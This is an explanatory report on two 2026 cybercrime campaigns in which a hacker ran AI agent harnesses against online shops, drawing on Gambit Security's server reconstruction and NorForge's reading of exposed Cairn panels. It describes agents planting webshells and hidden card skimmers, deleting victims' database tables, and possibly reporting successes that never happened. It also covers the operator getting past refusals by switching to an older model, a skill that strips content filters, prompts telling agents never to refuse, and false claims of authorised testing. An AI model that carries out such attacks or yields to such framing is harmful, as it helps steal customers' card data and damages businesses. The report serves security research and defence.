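# How a Chinese-speaking hacker's AI-agent campaign was watched in 2026: the work of Gambit Security and NorForge

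## Who watched the hacker, and when

In September and October 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents, programs that work through a task on their own, to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Snorre Fagerland, principal threat researcher at the cybersecurity company NorForge, watched for about two weeks of that time. Fagerland had found the web pages from which the hacker ran the agents. The hacker had left them open to the internet, so Fagerland could read what the agents were trying and whether it had worked. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) made the case public on 19 October, and NorForge published Fagerland's report the same day.

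Almost four weeks earlier, on 22 September, another security company, Gambit Security, had described an earlier run of AI-agent attacks on online retailers. Gambit's team had recovered a server that the attacker used and reconstructed the attacks from its contents, as Eyal Sela (2026), the company's director of threat intelligence, reported in *Autonomous AI Agents are breaking into hundreds of Online Retailers*. That report prompted NorForge's search. As Snorre Fagerland (2026) recounts in *Inside Cairn*, Gambit had named the AI tools on the attacker's server, and tools of that kind often come with a web page that their users forget to lock. Fagerland went looking for such pages and found hackers at work.

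So Fagerland, not Sela, watched the hacker in the Reuters story. Sela did the earlier reconstruction. Here, "the July–September campaign" means the attacks that Gambit reconstructed, and "the September–October campaign" means the attacks that NorForge watched. The names don't imply that the same person ran both, or that different people did.

### Agents, harnesses and panels

PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes AI agents as software that works by itself on tasks people give it. The agents in these two cases are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, a text window for typing instructions to a computer.

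A language model on its own only produces text. To act on anything, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and tasks. To break into a shop's website, for example, an operator enters the site's address and a goal, and the harness passes both to the model. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. According to Sela, the harness that matters most here can repeat this cycle for hours, until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time, or the operator stops it.

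That harness is Cairn. It is open source, so anyone can download and run it, and it works step by step from a starting point to a stated goal. Snorre Fagerland describes Cairn as a general problem solver that people can also point at a website, and he objects to the common description of it as a hacking engine. Cairn's author, who goes by "le1xia0", wrote on X that it was not designed for hacking attacks. Security professionals also use such tools for penetration tests, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Some of the open pages NorForge found seemed to belong to legitimate testers, and NorForge did not identify them.

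A task in Cairn is called a project, which in these campaigns normally meant one target with one goal. The operator starts projects and reads their results on a panel, a web page that anyone with the address can open unless the operator has set a password. NorForge found more than 20 unprotected panels that it judged likely to be malicious. It grouped 14 of them under the label AIA0001 because their instructions were in Chinese and other details linked them. AIA0001 was by far the busiest operation NorForge saw.

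A staging server is a machine on which an attacker keeps tools, logs and stolen data. Whoever recovers one may find the stolen data and months of notes, but learns mainly about what has already happened. A panel shows the agents' work as they report it, including work they have not finished. This difference explains much of what each researcher could know.

Webshells and skimmers, two kinds of planted code, come up repeatedly in both cases. A webshell is a script on a web server that lets an intruder run commands there. Many of the projects aimed to plant one. NorForge includes a diagram of an attack on a major US online retailer that ended with a webshell on the retailer's site. A skimmer is a script on a shop's website that copies customers' card details, usually as they type them in at the checkout. Gambit found that the attacker in the July–September campaign had put skimmers on the sites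 of five companies.

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, which makes it possible to estimate what an attack cost. Fagerland estimated that the September–October campaign cost roughly $5,000.

### The two companies and their researchers

Fagerland has worked in cybersecurity for nearly three decades. Colliander (2026), in *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* ("Hacker let AI agents break into more than 100 companies"), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, writes that Fagerland spent those years analysing malicious code and that NorForge is Norwegian-led. The report on NorForge's blog gives only Fagerland's first name; his full name and job title come from Reuters.

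Einar Oftedal founded NorForge and is its chief executive. According to mnemonic's *Einar Oftedal*, a guest biography on a podcast site, the company helps technology firms reorganise their research, engineering and product work around AI. Oftedal earlier led engineering, research and security teams at Symantec, NortonLifeLock and Blue Coat, and helped build Norway's national cybersecurity capabilities. On its website, NorForge says it works on trust in autonomous systems and on AI security.

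Gambit Security is an Israeli startup that had published several investigations of criminals who use AI by September 2026. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* summarises one, in which a single hacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 with the help of Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit counted 1,088 prompts from the hacker and 5,317 commands that resulted from them. Another investigation, published on 27 August 2026 and reported by Satter for Reuters that day, described how Russian-speaking hackers had used Cursor, SpaceX's AI coding assistant, to help them break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms earlier that year.

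In both of those cases, Gambit published some time after the break-ins it described. But Sela's September report came only a week after the last attacks it covers in detail, and it described the campaign as still running. Sela called the findings interim and warned that a few errors were possible because there was so much material and the analysis was at an early stage.

### The order of events

*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the fullest dates for the September–October campaign. It is an insurance trade publication's reprint of the Reuters story.

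| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July | The attacks that Gambit later reconstructs begin | Sela |
| 10–15 September | The days Gambit documents most closely; the attacker launches 105 Cairn projects | Sela |
| 22 September | Gambit publishes Sela's report | Sela |
| 25 September | The September–October campaign begins | Claims Journal |
| About 2 October | Fagerland finds the first open panels in malicious use | Claims Journal |
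| 19 October | NorForge publishes its report and Reuters its story | Snorre Fagerland; Reuters |

Fagerland found the first panels a week into the September–October campaign, so nobody at NorForge can have watched that week as it happened. NorForge and Reuters must have learned what they know about it later, from the records that Cairn keeps of its projects. A successful break-in typically took the agents around 23 hours, so many of the earliest ones were probably over before Fagerland found the panels.

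The live watching that Reuters reported therefore lasted about two weeks, all in October. Reuters took its last count of the hacker's attempts, more than 1,200 sites, around 16 October, late in the week before it published. The campaign had then been running for three weeks, and nobody had watched it for one of those weeks. During the other two, Fagerland had time to return to the panel and see how far the agents had got, because an attack could run for most of a day.

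Fagerland also did not see the whole operation from 2 October onwards. The first searches found only a handful of open panels, and further scans found new ones as they came online. NorForge eventually attributed 14 panels to AIA0001, so it must have found some of them after the first batch. "About 2 October" is best read as the earliest date the watching could have started. It started later for some panels, though NorForge would have missed little of a panel's history if it found the panel soon after it went online.

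The evidence that anyone watched the hacker live starts with Fagerland's own account, which NorForge supports with pictures of the panels, blacked out where they show victims' names and passwords. Reuters journalists also reviewed the hacker's Cairn activity themselves and identified victims whom NorForge had left unnamed. Colliander, citing the Norwegian newspaper Dagens Næringsliv, likewise reports that the open panels let NorForge follow the intrusions in real time, and treats Gambit's investigation as earlier and separate.

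Readers could still confuse the two campaigns because both involved short instructions in Chinese, used Cairn, and targeted online shops. The number 100 also appears in both, but it refers to companies the hacker broke into in the September–October campaign and to attempts in the July–September one. In the July–September campaign, the attacker launched 105 projects in six days, and Gambit counted at least 27 companies compromised in that time.

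The press coverage also overlapped. In *Brukte KI til å angripe 100 selskaper* ("Used AI to attack 100 companies"), which appeared in the Norwegian technology publication Digi.no on 6 October, Knudsen (2026) wrote that, according to Gambit, the attacks were still going on. By then Fagerland had been reading open panels for about four days, and NorForge had not yet published anything. Someone who read the Reuters story two weeks later could reasonably have mistaken it for a continuation of Gambit's investigation.

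Gambit did some checks in real time, which may add to the confusion. Sela's team looked at retailers' websites and found some of the skimmers still in place, which confirmed the damage to the victims. For the attacker's instructions, tools and stolen card data, Gambit relied on the staging server.

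## What Gambit Security reconstructed from a recovered server

The staging server from the July–September campaign held stolen data and the attacker's tools, along with the logs the AI agents kept as they worked and the instructions a human had typed to them. Gambit also had some of the operator's bookkeeping, including a review of what 101 completed scans of possible targets had cost.

Sela writes that Gambit's team recovered the server but doesn't explain how. According to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) ("Hacker used AI agents to steal data on more than 600,000 bank cards"), the attacker had left the infrastructure open to the internet. This is weak evidence, because InternetUA took its article from another site, but it fits similar cases. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* describes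 how Gambit also drew on exposed infrastructure in its August investigation of the hackers who used Cursor. In that case, the team had six weeks of logs showing an operator directing the coding assistant inside ten organisations.

ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) describes a similar find by another security company, SOCRadar. In November, SOCRadar found a server open to the internet with agent logs, scripts and stolen card data on it. The server's operator had used two of the three harnesses in Gambit's case against companies that process payments.

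Gambit's most precise figures from the server cover two short periods, 23–31 August for the scans and 10–15 September for the intrusions. The rest of the campaign is known only roughly. Sela dates the attacks back to July and estimates that they affected at least tens of companies beyond those in the detailed count.

Gambit may also have missed activity on other machines. InternetUA, citing the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that the attacker kept creating new servers after Gambit and its partners began trying to shut the operation down.

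### What counted as a compromise

Sela based the claims about victims on three kinds of evidence. The most direct was the stolen data and related tools on the server. The second was the skimmers on victims' public websites. Gambit counted some that were already gone because scanning services that keep records of website code had logged them. The third was the attacker's logs and the agents' own reports of what they had done.

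The agents' reports are the weakest of this evidence, because a language model can report a success that didn't happen or mistake an error message for a way into a system. Gambit warned that some of its findings relied on such reports and could be wrong, as Antipov (2026) notes in *ИИ-агенты взломали десятки магазинов и украли данные 600 тысяч карт* ("AI agents broke into dozens of shops and stole data on 600,000 cards").

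Sela relied on them anyway, because Gambit could check substantial parts of the agents' claims against the stolen data and the live websites, and those parts proved accurate. Where Gambit couldn't check a claim this way, it gave weight to the claim in combination with the attack logs. These might contain a response from the victim's server showing that a step had worked, or a list of what the agent had reached.

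This is a reasonable way to work through a large amount of material in a week, but the claims that Gambit could check are not a fair sample of all the claims. Card data turns up on a staging server, and a skimmer on a public page, only when a break-in is well advanced. A false claim of success would normally leave neither, so most false claims would be among those that Gambit couldn't check. The accuracy of the checked claims is therefore weaker evidence about the others than it first seems.

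The attack logs partly make up for this. They record responses that came from victims' servers rather than from the model, so an investigator can read them and judge whether the agent understood them correctly. The logs are less useful where they are incomplete, and Sela listed incomplete data among the reasons to expect a few errors.

Sela also estimated that the campaign was larger than the report shows. Gambit may have both counted a few companies that the agents never really got into and missed a larger number that they did. Nobody outside Gambit seems to have settled how many companies the agents got into. In *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, an article in the technology publication The Next Web, Constantin (2026) states that the publication had not independently verified the findings.

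### The three harnesses

The operator used three open-source harnesses and gave each a different main job.

| Harness | Job in the campaign | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Strix | Finding weaknesses | GLM 5.2, later DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Cairn | Carrying out the intrusion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Hermes | Directing the campaign, and some hacking of its own | Claude Opus 4.6 |

GLM is made by the Chinese company Z.ai, the DeepSeek models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Claude by Anthropic. The operator reached them through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one account. InternetUA also lists Kimi, another Chinese model, but Sela does not match it to any of the harnesses.

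Strix is a penetration-testing tool that examines a target and reports weaknesses an intruder could use. Between 23 and 31 August, the operator ran it 146 times against 138 hosts (machines or addresses on the internet), so the operator can have scanned only a few of them more than once. The scans totalled 633 hours but took 195 hours of clock time. On average, each scan lasted a little over four hours, and about three ran at once.

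Antipov writes that the operator preferred shops that ran their own software, believing these would be easier to break into. In one case the operator loaded 301 possible targets at once and told the agent to look only for severe weaknesses.

The hacker then used some of the Strix reports as starting points for attacks with Cairn. The objective might be administrator access or the ability to run commands on the server. The agent worked out its route during the attack by probing the site and observing the results, so its methods mostly differed from one victim to the next. Investigators working from the victims' side often connect break-ins by their shared techniques, and here there may have been few.

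In one completed project, an agent carried out an attack whose steps nobody had written out for it beforehand. It used a flaw in the victim's website to get past a second login check and into the administrators' pages, then took control of the server and reached the company's internal systems. According to Antipov, it then found the key it needed to decrypt stored card numbers.

Hermes was the harness the operator dealt with most directly. It is a general-purpose agent that keeps a memory between sessions, can search an archive of past sessions and can run jobs on a schedule. It also has "skills", written instructions for particular kinds of task, which it can write and edit itself. On this server, Hermes had 121 skills, 78 of them for attacks. It also loaded a persona, a standing description of the role the model should play, written in Chinese and titled "SOUL - Red Team Operator". A red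 team attacks an organisation with its permission to test its defences.

The operator used Hermes to launch intrusions, steer them and decide what to do with a victim once the agents had broken in. Hermes could also hack targets directly, so the division of labour was less strict than the table suggests, and some break-ins may never have involved Cairn.

Sela reports that the operator ran Hermes on Opus 4.6 after newer models had refused the requests. The refusals were an obstacle, but the same service offered an older model that would still do the work. The operator had also added a skill for removing Hermes's own content filters.

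### Six days in September

Gambit could see the state of only 48 of the 105 Cairn projects that the operator launched between 10 and 15 September. Someone had deleted the other 57, and Gambit couldn't recover them. Gambit's count of at least 27 compromised companies covers the same six days. When the agents got in, they usually did so in less than a day, and often in only a few hours.

The figure of 27 is best read as a minimum count of victims. It doesn't give a reliable success rate, either as a share of all 105 projects (about a quarter) or of the 48 that survived (more than half). More than half of the projects are missing, and they may not resemble the ones that survived. The 48 would make the agents look more successful than they were if the operator deleted failed projects to clear space, and less successful if the operator deleted projects that had served their purpose. The 27 may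 also include break-ins that the operator carried out through Hermes.

Sela writes that the 27 companies were compromised "to varying degrees". The attacker took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two of them. For others, Gambit reports only "some level of access", which could mean access to anything from a minor system to an important one. This second group includes the best-known victims, among them a major US airline, a large industrial supplies distributor, an online fashion retailer and a hospitality company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue. Gambit did not say that the attacker had taken card data from the airline, for example.

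### Cards and skimmers

The card records are the most solid finding in the report because the data was on the server. Antipov says US banks had issued 488,372 of the cards, or 79%, which would put the total at roughly 618,000. Thousands more belonged to customers in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and New Zealand.

Gambit had the stolen data, an advantage Reuters lacked in its story on the September–October campaign. Reuters could not determine whether those break-ins had led to data theft, according to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies*.

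The two companies in Gambit's case lost more unexpired cards than SOCRadar later found. Gambit's count of 600,000 excludes expired cards, while ThreatRoundup reports that only 400,250 of the 737,793 card numbers in SOCRadar's find were still unexpired.

The 600,000 records came from the companies' own systems, so the figure doesn't seem to include whatever the skimmers collected. Gambit's published totals don't include a figure for the skimmed data.

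Sources differ on how many sites had skimmers. In the report's opening summary, Sela writes that the attacker installed them on the websites of five companies. Constantin and Antipov, both reporting on Gambit's findings, write that Gambit confirmed skimmers at 19 of the victims. *600 ezer bankkártya adatait lophatták el AI-ügynökök segítségével* ("AI agents may have helped steal the data of 600,000 bank cards"), an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, gives the same figure. The two figures probably count different things, perhaps because the summary applies a stricter test, but none of these articles explains the difference. It would be safest to treat five as the number in Gambit's headline findings and 19 as the fuller count.

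According to PCWPlus, Gambit also found skimmers on more than 100 other websites, with the help of a security researcher. Together with the 19, these make up the total of at least 119 sites in Antipov's article. Gambit used different evidence to link the extra sites to the campaign, which was that their skimmers were connected to the same infrastructure. This is good evidence that the same operation was collecting the card details, but it doesn't show how the skimmers got there or whether AI agents broke into all of those sites.

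The attacker carefully hid the skimmers. Usually the agent added the code to a file that the shop's website already used and reset the file's date so the change would not show. In other cases it put the code in a block of Google's tracking code, in the shop's database, or in cloud storage that the site loaded its files from. The location depended on what kind of access the agent had obtained.

At a US wine retailer, restoring a clean copy of the site did not keep the skimmer off, because the agent had left behind a scheduled job that checked the altered file every two minutes and added the skimmer again if it was missing. Gambit's checks on live websites can confirm that a skimmer is present at a given moment, but someone has to examine the shop's server to find out what keeps restoring it.

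### What the human typed

Sela describes the operation as almost entirely unattended. The best evidence is that the operator typed only 1,951 prompts into Hermes over 260 sessions, or about 7.5 per session. Sela estimates that each target took only a few prompts.

The prompts were also short, mostly instructions in Chinese to start an attack or take a general next step. One reads, in Gambit's translation, "read the vulnerability report and start". In another, the operator asks about a report, "is there anything worth doing here?" Here the operator was handing over part of the choice of targets as well as the attacks.

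Sela's report quotes 15 of the prompts, less than 1% of the total. Because they are so few and Sela chose them, they can't show how the operator divided their attention across the campaign, but they do show some of the decisions the operator still made. In several, the operator tells the agent which possibility to test first or tells it to look up a particular technique. In another, the operator asks it to verify a result in a different way, presumably because the first answer was not convincing.

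Five of the 15 deal with planted code or covering tracks. The operator asks whether some code will stand out and objects to where the agent placed a script on a page. Elsewhere the operator tells the agent which traces to clear and which files to leave alone. The agent could evidently break into a shop and still do something a careful administrator would notice, and the operator knew enough about websites to correct it.

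The number of prompts also leaves out some of the human work. Somebody had to set up the server and the harnesses, pay for the models, draw up lists of targets and add the skill that removed the filters. Most of this might not have appeared as prompts to Hermes. The prompts don't show what happened to the cards afterwards, either. The record supports the claim that the agents did most of the hacking with little supervision, but it is weaker evidence about how much work the whole criminal business required.

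It also contains little about who the operator was. The prompts and persona were in Chinese, but Gambit did not connect the campaign to a named group or a country. PCWPlus adds that instructions in Chinese are not enough evidence to make that connection.

### The deleted tables

An agent deleted 180 tables from a bicycle retailer's database, which was of no obvious use to the attacker. A table is a set of records of one kind, such as customers or orders.

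Antipov explains that the agent had created temporary tables in the shop's database to help it process the information there. When it finished, it deleted tables by name, but it chose the names too broadly and also deleted tables belonging to the shop, including backups that the shop's administrators had made.

Keeping a spare copy of a table in the same database gives some protection against ordinary mistakes, but not against an intruder or a careless agent who can delete anything there. Neither Antipov nor PCWPlus reports whether the retailer had copies elsewhere, so it is hard to tell how much data it permanently lost.

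The overly broad deletion looks like an accident, but some of the risk was deliberate, because an agent could destroy a victim's records just by following its instructions correctly. Hermes included an instruction to delete the original payment data from a shop's database after stealing it, if the shop used Magento, a common software package for running online stores.

PCWPlus writes that the excessive deletion was only part of the explanation of what happened at the bicycle retailer. The standing instruction to delete data may also have contributed, though it is unclear from the published accounts how much. The retailer may not have been the only company affected. Sela writes that deletion or cleanup by the agents disrupted victims' operations in "some of the breaches", but doesn't give a number in the summary.

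## What an open Cairn panel shows an outsider

NorForge worked mainly from the hackers' own panels, whereas Gambit had a server. The panels were so informative because of how Cairn organises its agents' work.

### From origin to goal

An operator starts a Cairn project by entering an origin and a goal. The origin is what the operator already knows, such as a website's address. The goal is the result that would count as success. According to oritera's *Cairn*, the documentation that comes with the code, the work between the two is a search for an unknown path. The agents have no fixed roles, and nobody gives them a plan.

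As they search, the agents record facts, which are things they have found, and intents, which are things they propose to try next. The operator can add hints at any time, for instance to point out something the agents have overlooked. All these entries go on a blackboard, a shared record that every agent on the project reads.

A project begins with an agent trying to solve the whole problem in one go and reporting what it finds. If that isn't enough, an agent reads the entire board and judges whether the facts already meet the goal. If they don't, it can write new intents. Other agents then each carry out one intent and report one fact, and several can work at the same time.

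Reading and exploring alternate in this way until the project ends. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes 25 Cairn operations that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined. The shortest took 20 minutes and the longest more than 50 hours.

The agents communicate only through the board. Each receives a prompt, does its task and returns a result, which a separate program writes on the board, where other agents can read it.

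### An invented example

In this invented example, someone wants to find out what year an old photograph of a town square was taken. The table shows what the board might contain by the end of the project.

| Step | Kind of entry | What the board contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Origin | A scan of the photograph and the name of the town |
| 2 | Goal | The year of the photograph |
| 3 | Fact | The picture shows a tram in front of the town hall |
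| 4 | Intent | Find out when trams ran past the town hall |
| 5 | Intent | Find out when the town hall last looked like this |
| 6 | Fact | Trams ran there from 1928 to 1951 |
| 7 | Fact | The town hall got a new clock tower in 1936, and the picture shows the old one |
| 8 | Hint | Look at the cinema on the left |
| 9 | Intent | Find out when the film on the cinema's poster came to the town |
| 10 | Fact | The film opened there in March 1934 |
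| 11 | Result | Goal met: 1934 |

The first agent described the picture but couldn't date it. A second read the board and wrote two intents, which two more agents explored at the same time. Each looked up one end of a date range, and together they narrowed the date to between 1928 and 1936. The operator then noticed the cinema, and the next agent to read the board turned that hint into an intent. After one more fact, an agent judged that the project had reached its goal.

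A stranger who opened this panel could follow the whole search, including where the operator helped, but would not learn who the operator was or why the date mattered. They would also have to trust the answer, because the panel would look the same even if the cinema had shown the film again in 1935 and the photograph came from that year.

In an attack, the origin might be a shop's website and the goal administrator access. The facts would include the site's weaknesses and any passwords the agents had found. An agent that finds a password has to put it on the board in usable form so the others can log in with it. An operator therefore can't keep such details off the board without hindering the agents, and anyone who can read the board can follow the attack as it develops.

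Cairn also saves the board to disk, so the record remains after a project ends unless someone deletes it. Someone had deleted the records of more than half of the projects on Gambit's server.

### The author's reply

Cairn can work on a photograph as well as a website because its basic design contains nothing specific to hacking. Its author, le1xia0, wrote on X that Cairn was an innovative architecture for multiple agents and was "not designed for hacking attacks". The author added that if people used it for harmful attacks, "that is not my intention". Claims Journal reports that le1xia0 acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its list of questions.

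The documentation partly supports this. oritera lists mathematical proof among the problems with the same structure, and tells users to work only on systems where they have explicit permission. Gambit's Sela also regards Cairn as a general tool. In an interview for *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026), Sela said that it had no internal structure for cybersecurity, which made it less predictable than a more specialised tool.

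But Cairn's documentation says its developers first validated it in penetration testing, and gives its results in a contest held by the Chinese technology company Tencent. Cairn's team was the only one of 610 to solve all 54 problems, and it finished third overall. Zorz adds that Cairn's standard prompts already tell the model never to refuse a task.

The author's reply is consistent with all this if "hacking attacks" means attacks without permission. A penetration tester and a criminal may take the same steps against the same website, but the tester has the owner's permission. Cairn's developers leave it to the user to get that permission.

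### How NorForge found the panels

Some companies continually scan the internet and sell searchable records of the machines that respond. After reading Gambit's report, Snorre Fagerland used two of these services to look for pages belonging to AI harnesses. Most of the pages required a login, but Cairn's users seemed to be among the most careless.

The panel was probably open because Cairn doesn't come with a login. In *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, the developer slabb (2026) reached this conclusion by reading the source code, then ran a copy with the attack functions off and could read the whole blackboard. An operator who wants privacy has to add a login or keep the page off the public internet. The attackers Unit 42 studied ran a modified copy of Cairn that had a login page.

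Fagerland found many Cairn panels over a few days. Some were empty and some were protected. Others looked like demonstrations or the work of legitimate testers. After excluding these, Fagerland counted more than 20 that were probably malicious.

Fagerland writes that a considerable number of apparently legitimate testing operations left their panels open. A criminal who finds one can read about the client's weaknesses, possibly before the client has fixed them.

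Judging which panels are malicious takes some care, because hackers may claim to be testers. The attackers Unit 42 studied told the model that every job was authorised security testing, and each operation produced a file stating that the client had approved the work. These claims helped get the model to cooperate, but they could also mislead an outsider reading the panel. The choice of targets is better evidence. Testers work for clients who have agreed to be tested, and it is hard to imagine a testing company having hundreds of unrelated online shops in several countries as clients at once.

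Amazon's threat intelligence team found an open Cairn panel before NorForge read one. Amazon found it on 10 September, 12 days before Gambit published its report, but did not publish its own account until 20 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026), the operator began attacking universities in East Asia on 8 September and the activity lasted about 48 hours, so Amazon's analysts found the panel around the time the activity ended.

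Fagerland thought all the malicious panels belonged to people after money, and saw no obvious sign of hackers working for a state. Fagerland's explanation was that such hackers presumably know how to secure a panel, not that they avoid Cairn. The attackers Unit 42 described fit this explanation. They had a login page, and Unit 42 judged with moderate confidence that they were collecting intelligence and had links to China.

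Amazon's case fits less well. Amazon attributed the open panel it found, also with moderate confidence, to an attacker linked to China, which does not necessarily mean the attacker works for the Chinese government. Greig reports that Google has also seen Cairn used in break-ins at US aerospace companies. The operators whose open panels NorForge found are therefore unlikely to be representative of everyone who attacks with Cairn. They made the basic mistake of leaving their panels open, and more careful operators could be pursuing quite different targets.

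### What was visible

On the malicious panels, an outsider could read:

- the names or addresses of the targets, including those the agents were still working on
- the operator's instructions, in the operator's own words, along with any hints added later
- the weaknesses the agents had found and what they planned to try next
- passwords, API keys (codes that give one program access to another) and other secrets from the targets' systems
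- whether the agents had reported reaching the goal.

The operators also exposed their own secrets to anyone who opened the panel. NorForge published a redacted image of one task that contained login details giving full control of the server where the attacker collected data. The operator had presumably included them so that the agents could deliver what they found.

A password or other secret shown on a panel may not work. NorForge identified hundreds of secrets, and an automated checking tool classified 11% of them as valid, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026). The other 89% may include passwords that their owners had since changed, secrets the tool couldn't test, and text that the agents or the researchers mistook for a secret, so 11% is a low estimate of how many had ever worked.

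Panels are also useful for studying failed attacks. Companies seldom announce failed break-ins, and many never notice them. On the panel Amazon found, one operation went on for 16 hours and 148 actions without success. In another, the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords without getting in. An outsider can count attempts as well as successes from a panel, which is how NorForge could estimate a success rate.

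### What a panel leaves out

A panel gives few clues about who is behind it. On Amazon's panel, the operator wrote in Simplified Chinese and the timestamps followed China Standard Time. These details narrow the search somewhat, but they fit a very large number of people, and an operator could fake both to mislead investigators.

The panel also has no record of work done elsewhere. In one of the operations Unit 42 studied, the operator began by giving the agents addresses, group names and shared passwords for a company's remote-access system. Someone must have gathered these beforehand, but the project would not necessarily show who did it or how. After an agent plants a webshell, the operator can also use it from any machine, and the board may not record that.

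Amazon's analysts could see the agents find and use a previously unknown flaw at one university. They could also see that the operator later sent the agents into a second university's network through a server there, but they could not see how the attacker had gained control of that server. Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (2026) explains that Amazon inferred the attacker had used the same flaw. Greig reports the use of the flaw at the second university without saying that it was inferred. The inference is plausible, but a reader of Greig's article alone would think Amazon had observed it.

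Reported successes need similar care. oritera defines a fact as a "confirmed, objective finding", but normally only the agent that reports a finding has confirmed it. The program that maintains the board keeps it consistent but doesn't test whether the entries are true. If one agent misreads a server's response, the others may build on the mistake, and an agent may eventually declare the project a success because of it.

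Radar Digital reports that NorForge's researchers verified some of the compromises directly, for example by finding the planted access tools on the victims' sites. Like Gambit's checks, these don't show how many of the other successes the agents reported were real. Each operator also set their own goals, so a count of completed projects would mix different standards of success. One operator might have asked for a webshell and another for something easier.

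A panel is an especially poor guide to how much data an attacker took. An agent may report that it reached a customer database, but that doesn't show whether anyone copied the contents. If the project's goal was only to get in, it could end before any theft began. Reuters couldn't determine from the hacker's Cairn activity how much data, if any, was stolen.

NorForge also could not see how many tokens the agents had used. Fagerland's figure of roughly $5,000 for the September–October campaign is therefore an estimate, which NorForge acknowledged was very uncertain.

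### Grouping the panels

After identifying the malicious panels, Fagerland had to work out which ones belonged together. Much of the activity fell into a handful of clusters. Each is labelled "AIA", for "AI Activity", followed by a serial number, which identifies a set of activity without attributing it to anyone.

Fagerland linked panels mainly by their targets, language and instructions. Language alone is the weakest evidence, because Cairn seems to have many Chinese-speaking users, and two panels with instructions in Chinese could easily belong to unrelated hackers. Similar targets are better evidence, particularly if two panels appear to cover parts of the same list. Closely matching instructions are better still, although hackers can copy prompts from one another.

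The 14 panels in AIA0001 also tended to use the same hosting company, and new ones appeared soon after the first searches. Unrelated people could match on any one of these points by coincidence, but they are much less likely to match on all of them within a few weeks.

The clusters had different goals. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three hackers or groups using Cairn to gain lasting access or steal money. One of the other hackers Fagerland observed stole a lot of credit card data, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

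NorForge gives AIA0001 a confidence rating of "high", which Fagerland applies in the text specifically to the claim that the cluster is malicious. Fagerland is more cautious elsewhere, calling the 14 panels "likely associated" with the group and writing that its aim "seems to be" to get into shops' systems and make money from the access later. Fagerland inferred the common ownership and the motive from the targets and instructions shown on the panels.

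Security researchers often attach different levels of confidence to claims in the same report. Bot Mutiny reports that Amazon had high confidence that its attackers had used a previously unknown flaw, but only moderate confidence that they had links to China. NorForge's "high" confidence likewise doesn't extend to every success the agents reported, or to anyone's identity.

An open panel also doesn't show how many people were involved. Fagerland calls AIA0001 a "group" in some places and an "actor" in others, while Reuters wrote about a single hacker. One person could run 14 panels, since the agents do most of the work, but so could a few people sharing the same instructions. Unit 42 was similarly unsure about the attackers it studied, and concluded that they were either one operator or a small team.

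## What the hacker's agents were seen doing

In its report of 19 October 2026, NorForge counted more than 1,100 attack projects on the 14 panels in AIA0001. Reuters counted more than 1,200 sites that the hacker's agents had tried to break into by about 16 October. Radar Digital gives both figures in one article without explaining the difference.

Both counts could be right, since NorForge counted projects, Reuters counted sites, and some projects may have covered more than one site. The counts may also come from different days. Fagerland gave Reuters the report before it came out, so NorForge's figure is probably older. At the campaign's average pace, the agents would have added another 100 sites in less than two days.

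The 1,200 attempts in the three weeks from 25 September averaged about 57 new sites a day. Successful attacks took about 23 hours each. If the failed ones lasted as long, roughly 55 attacks were under way at any moment, or about four on each panel. These are rough averages, because new panels came online during the campaign and the hacker may have started projects in batches.

### The targets and the tasks

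Snorre Fagerland writes that AIA0001 mostly targeted organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. Reuters adds Canada, and a task that NorForge translated and describes as typical names all four countries. Fagerland probably omits Canada because the hacker targeted fewer shops there.

The same task describes the targets as real online shops with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, probably in visits per month. It says Playwright, a program that operates a web browser automatically, had verified that customers could place orders. So someone had filtered the list, at least partly with software, before the agents started looking for weaknesses. The filter would have removed abandoned shops and sites that only looked like shops. The traffic range also excluded the smallest shops, which handle few payments, and the largest, which can usually afford better security.

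Some of the victims don't fit this description. One is the engine manufacturer Cummins, and another company said the affected site carried only product support information. The filter may have made mistakes, or the hacker may have used other lists. The agents may also have started with a company's shop and ended up in a different system that was easier to enter.

Fagerland concludes that AIA0001 used extensive automation to feed tasks to its agents. The wording of the translated task supports this, because it refers to the targets in the plural, as "confirmed real shopping/e-commerce websites", without details about any one of them. Someone attacking a single shop would have little reason to write this way. The text reads like a standard paragraph that a program attached to each new project, along with the address of the next site on the list.

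Claims Journal reports that the hacker outlined the preferred methods of attack in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, which is very little guidance for an attack that could last all day. One or two Chinese characters often make up a whole word, so 100 of them might come to about 60 words in English.

The hacker could be brief because Cairn has its own standing prompts and the language model already contains a great deal of information about how websites work and fail. The 100 characters are only what the hacker added. If most of the projects shared the same text, the hacker may have written no more than a few paragraphs for the whole campaign.

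### What counted as a breach

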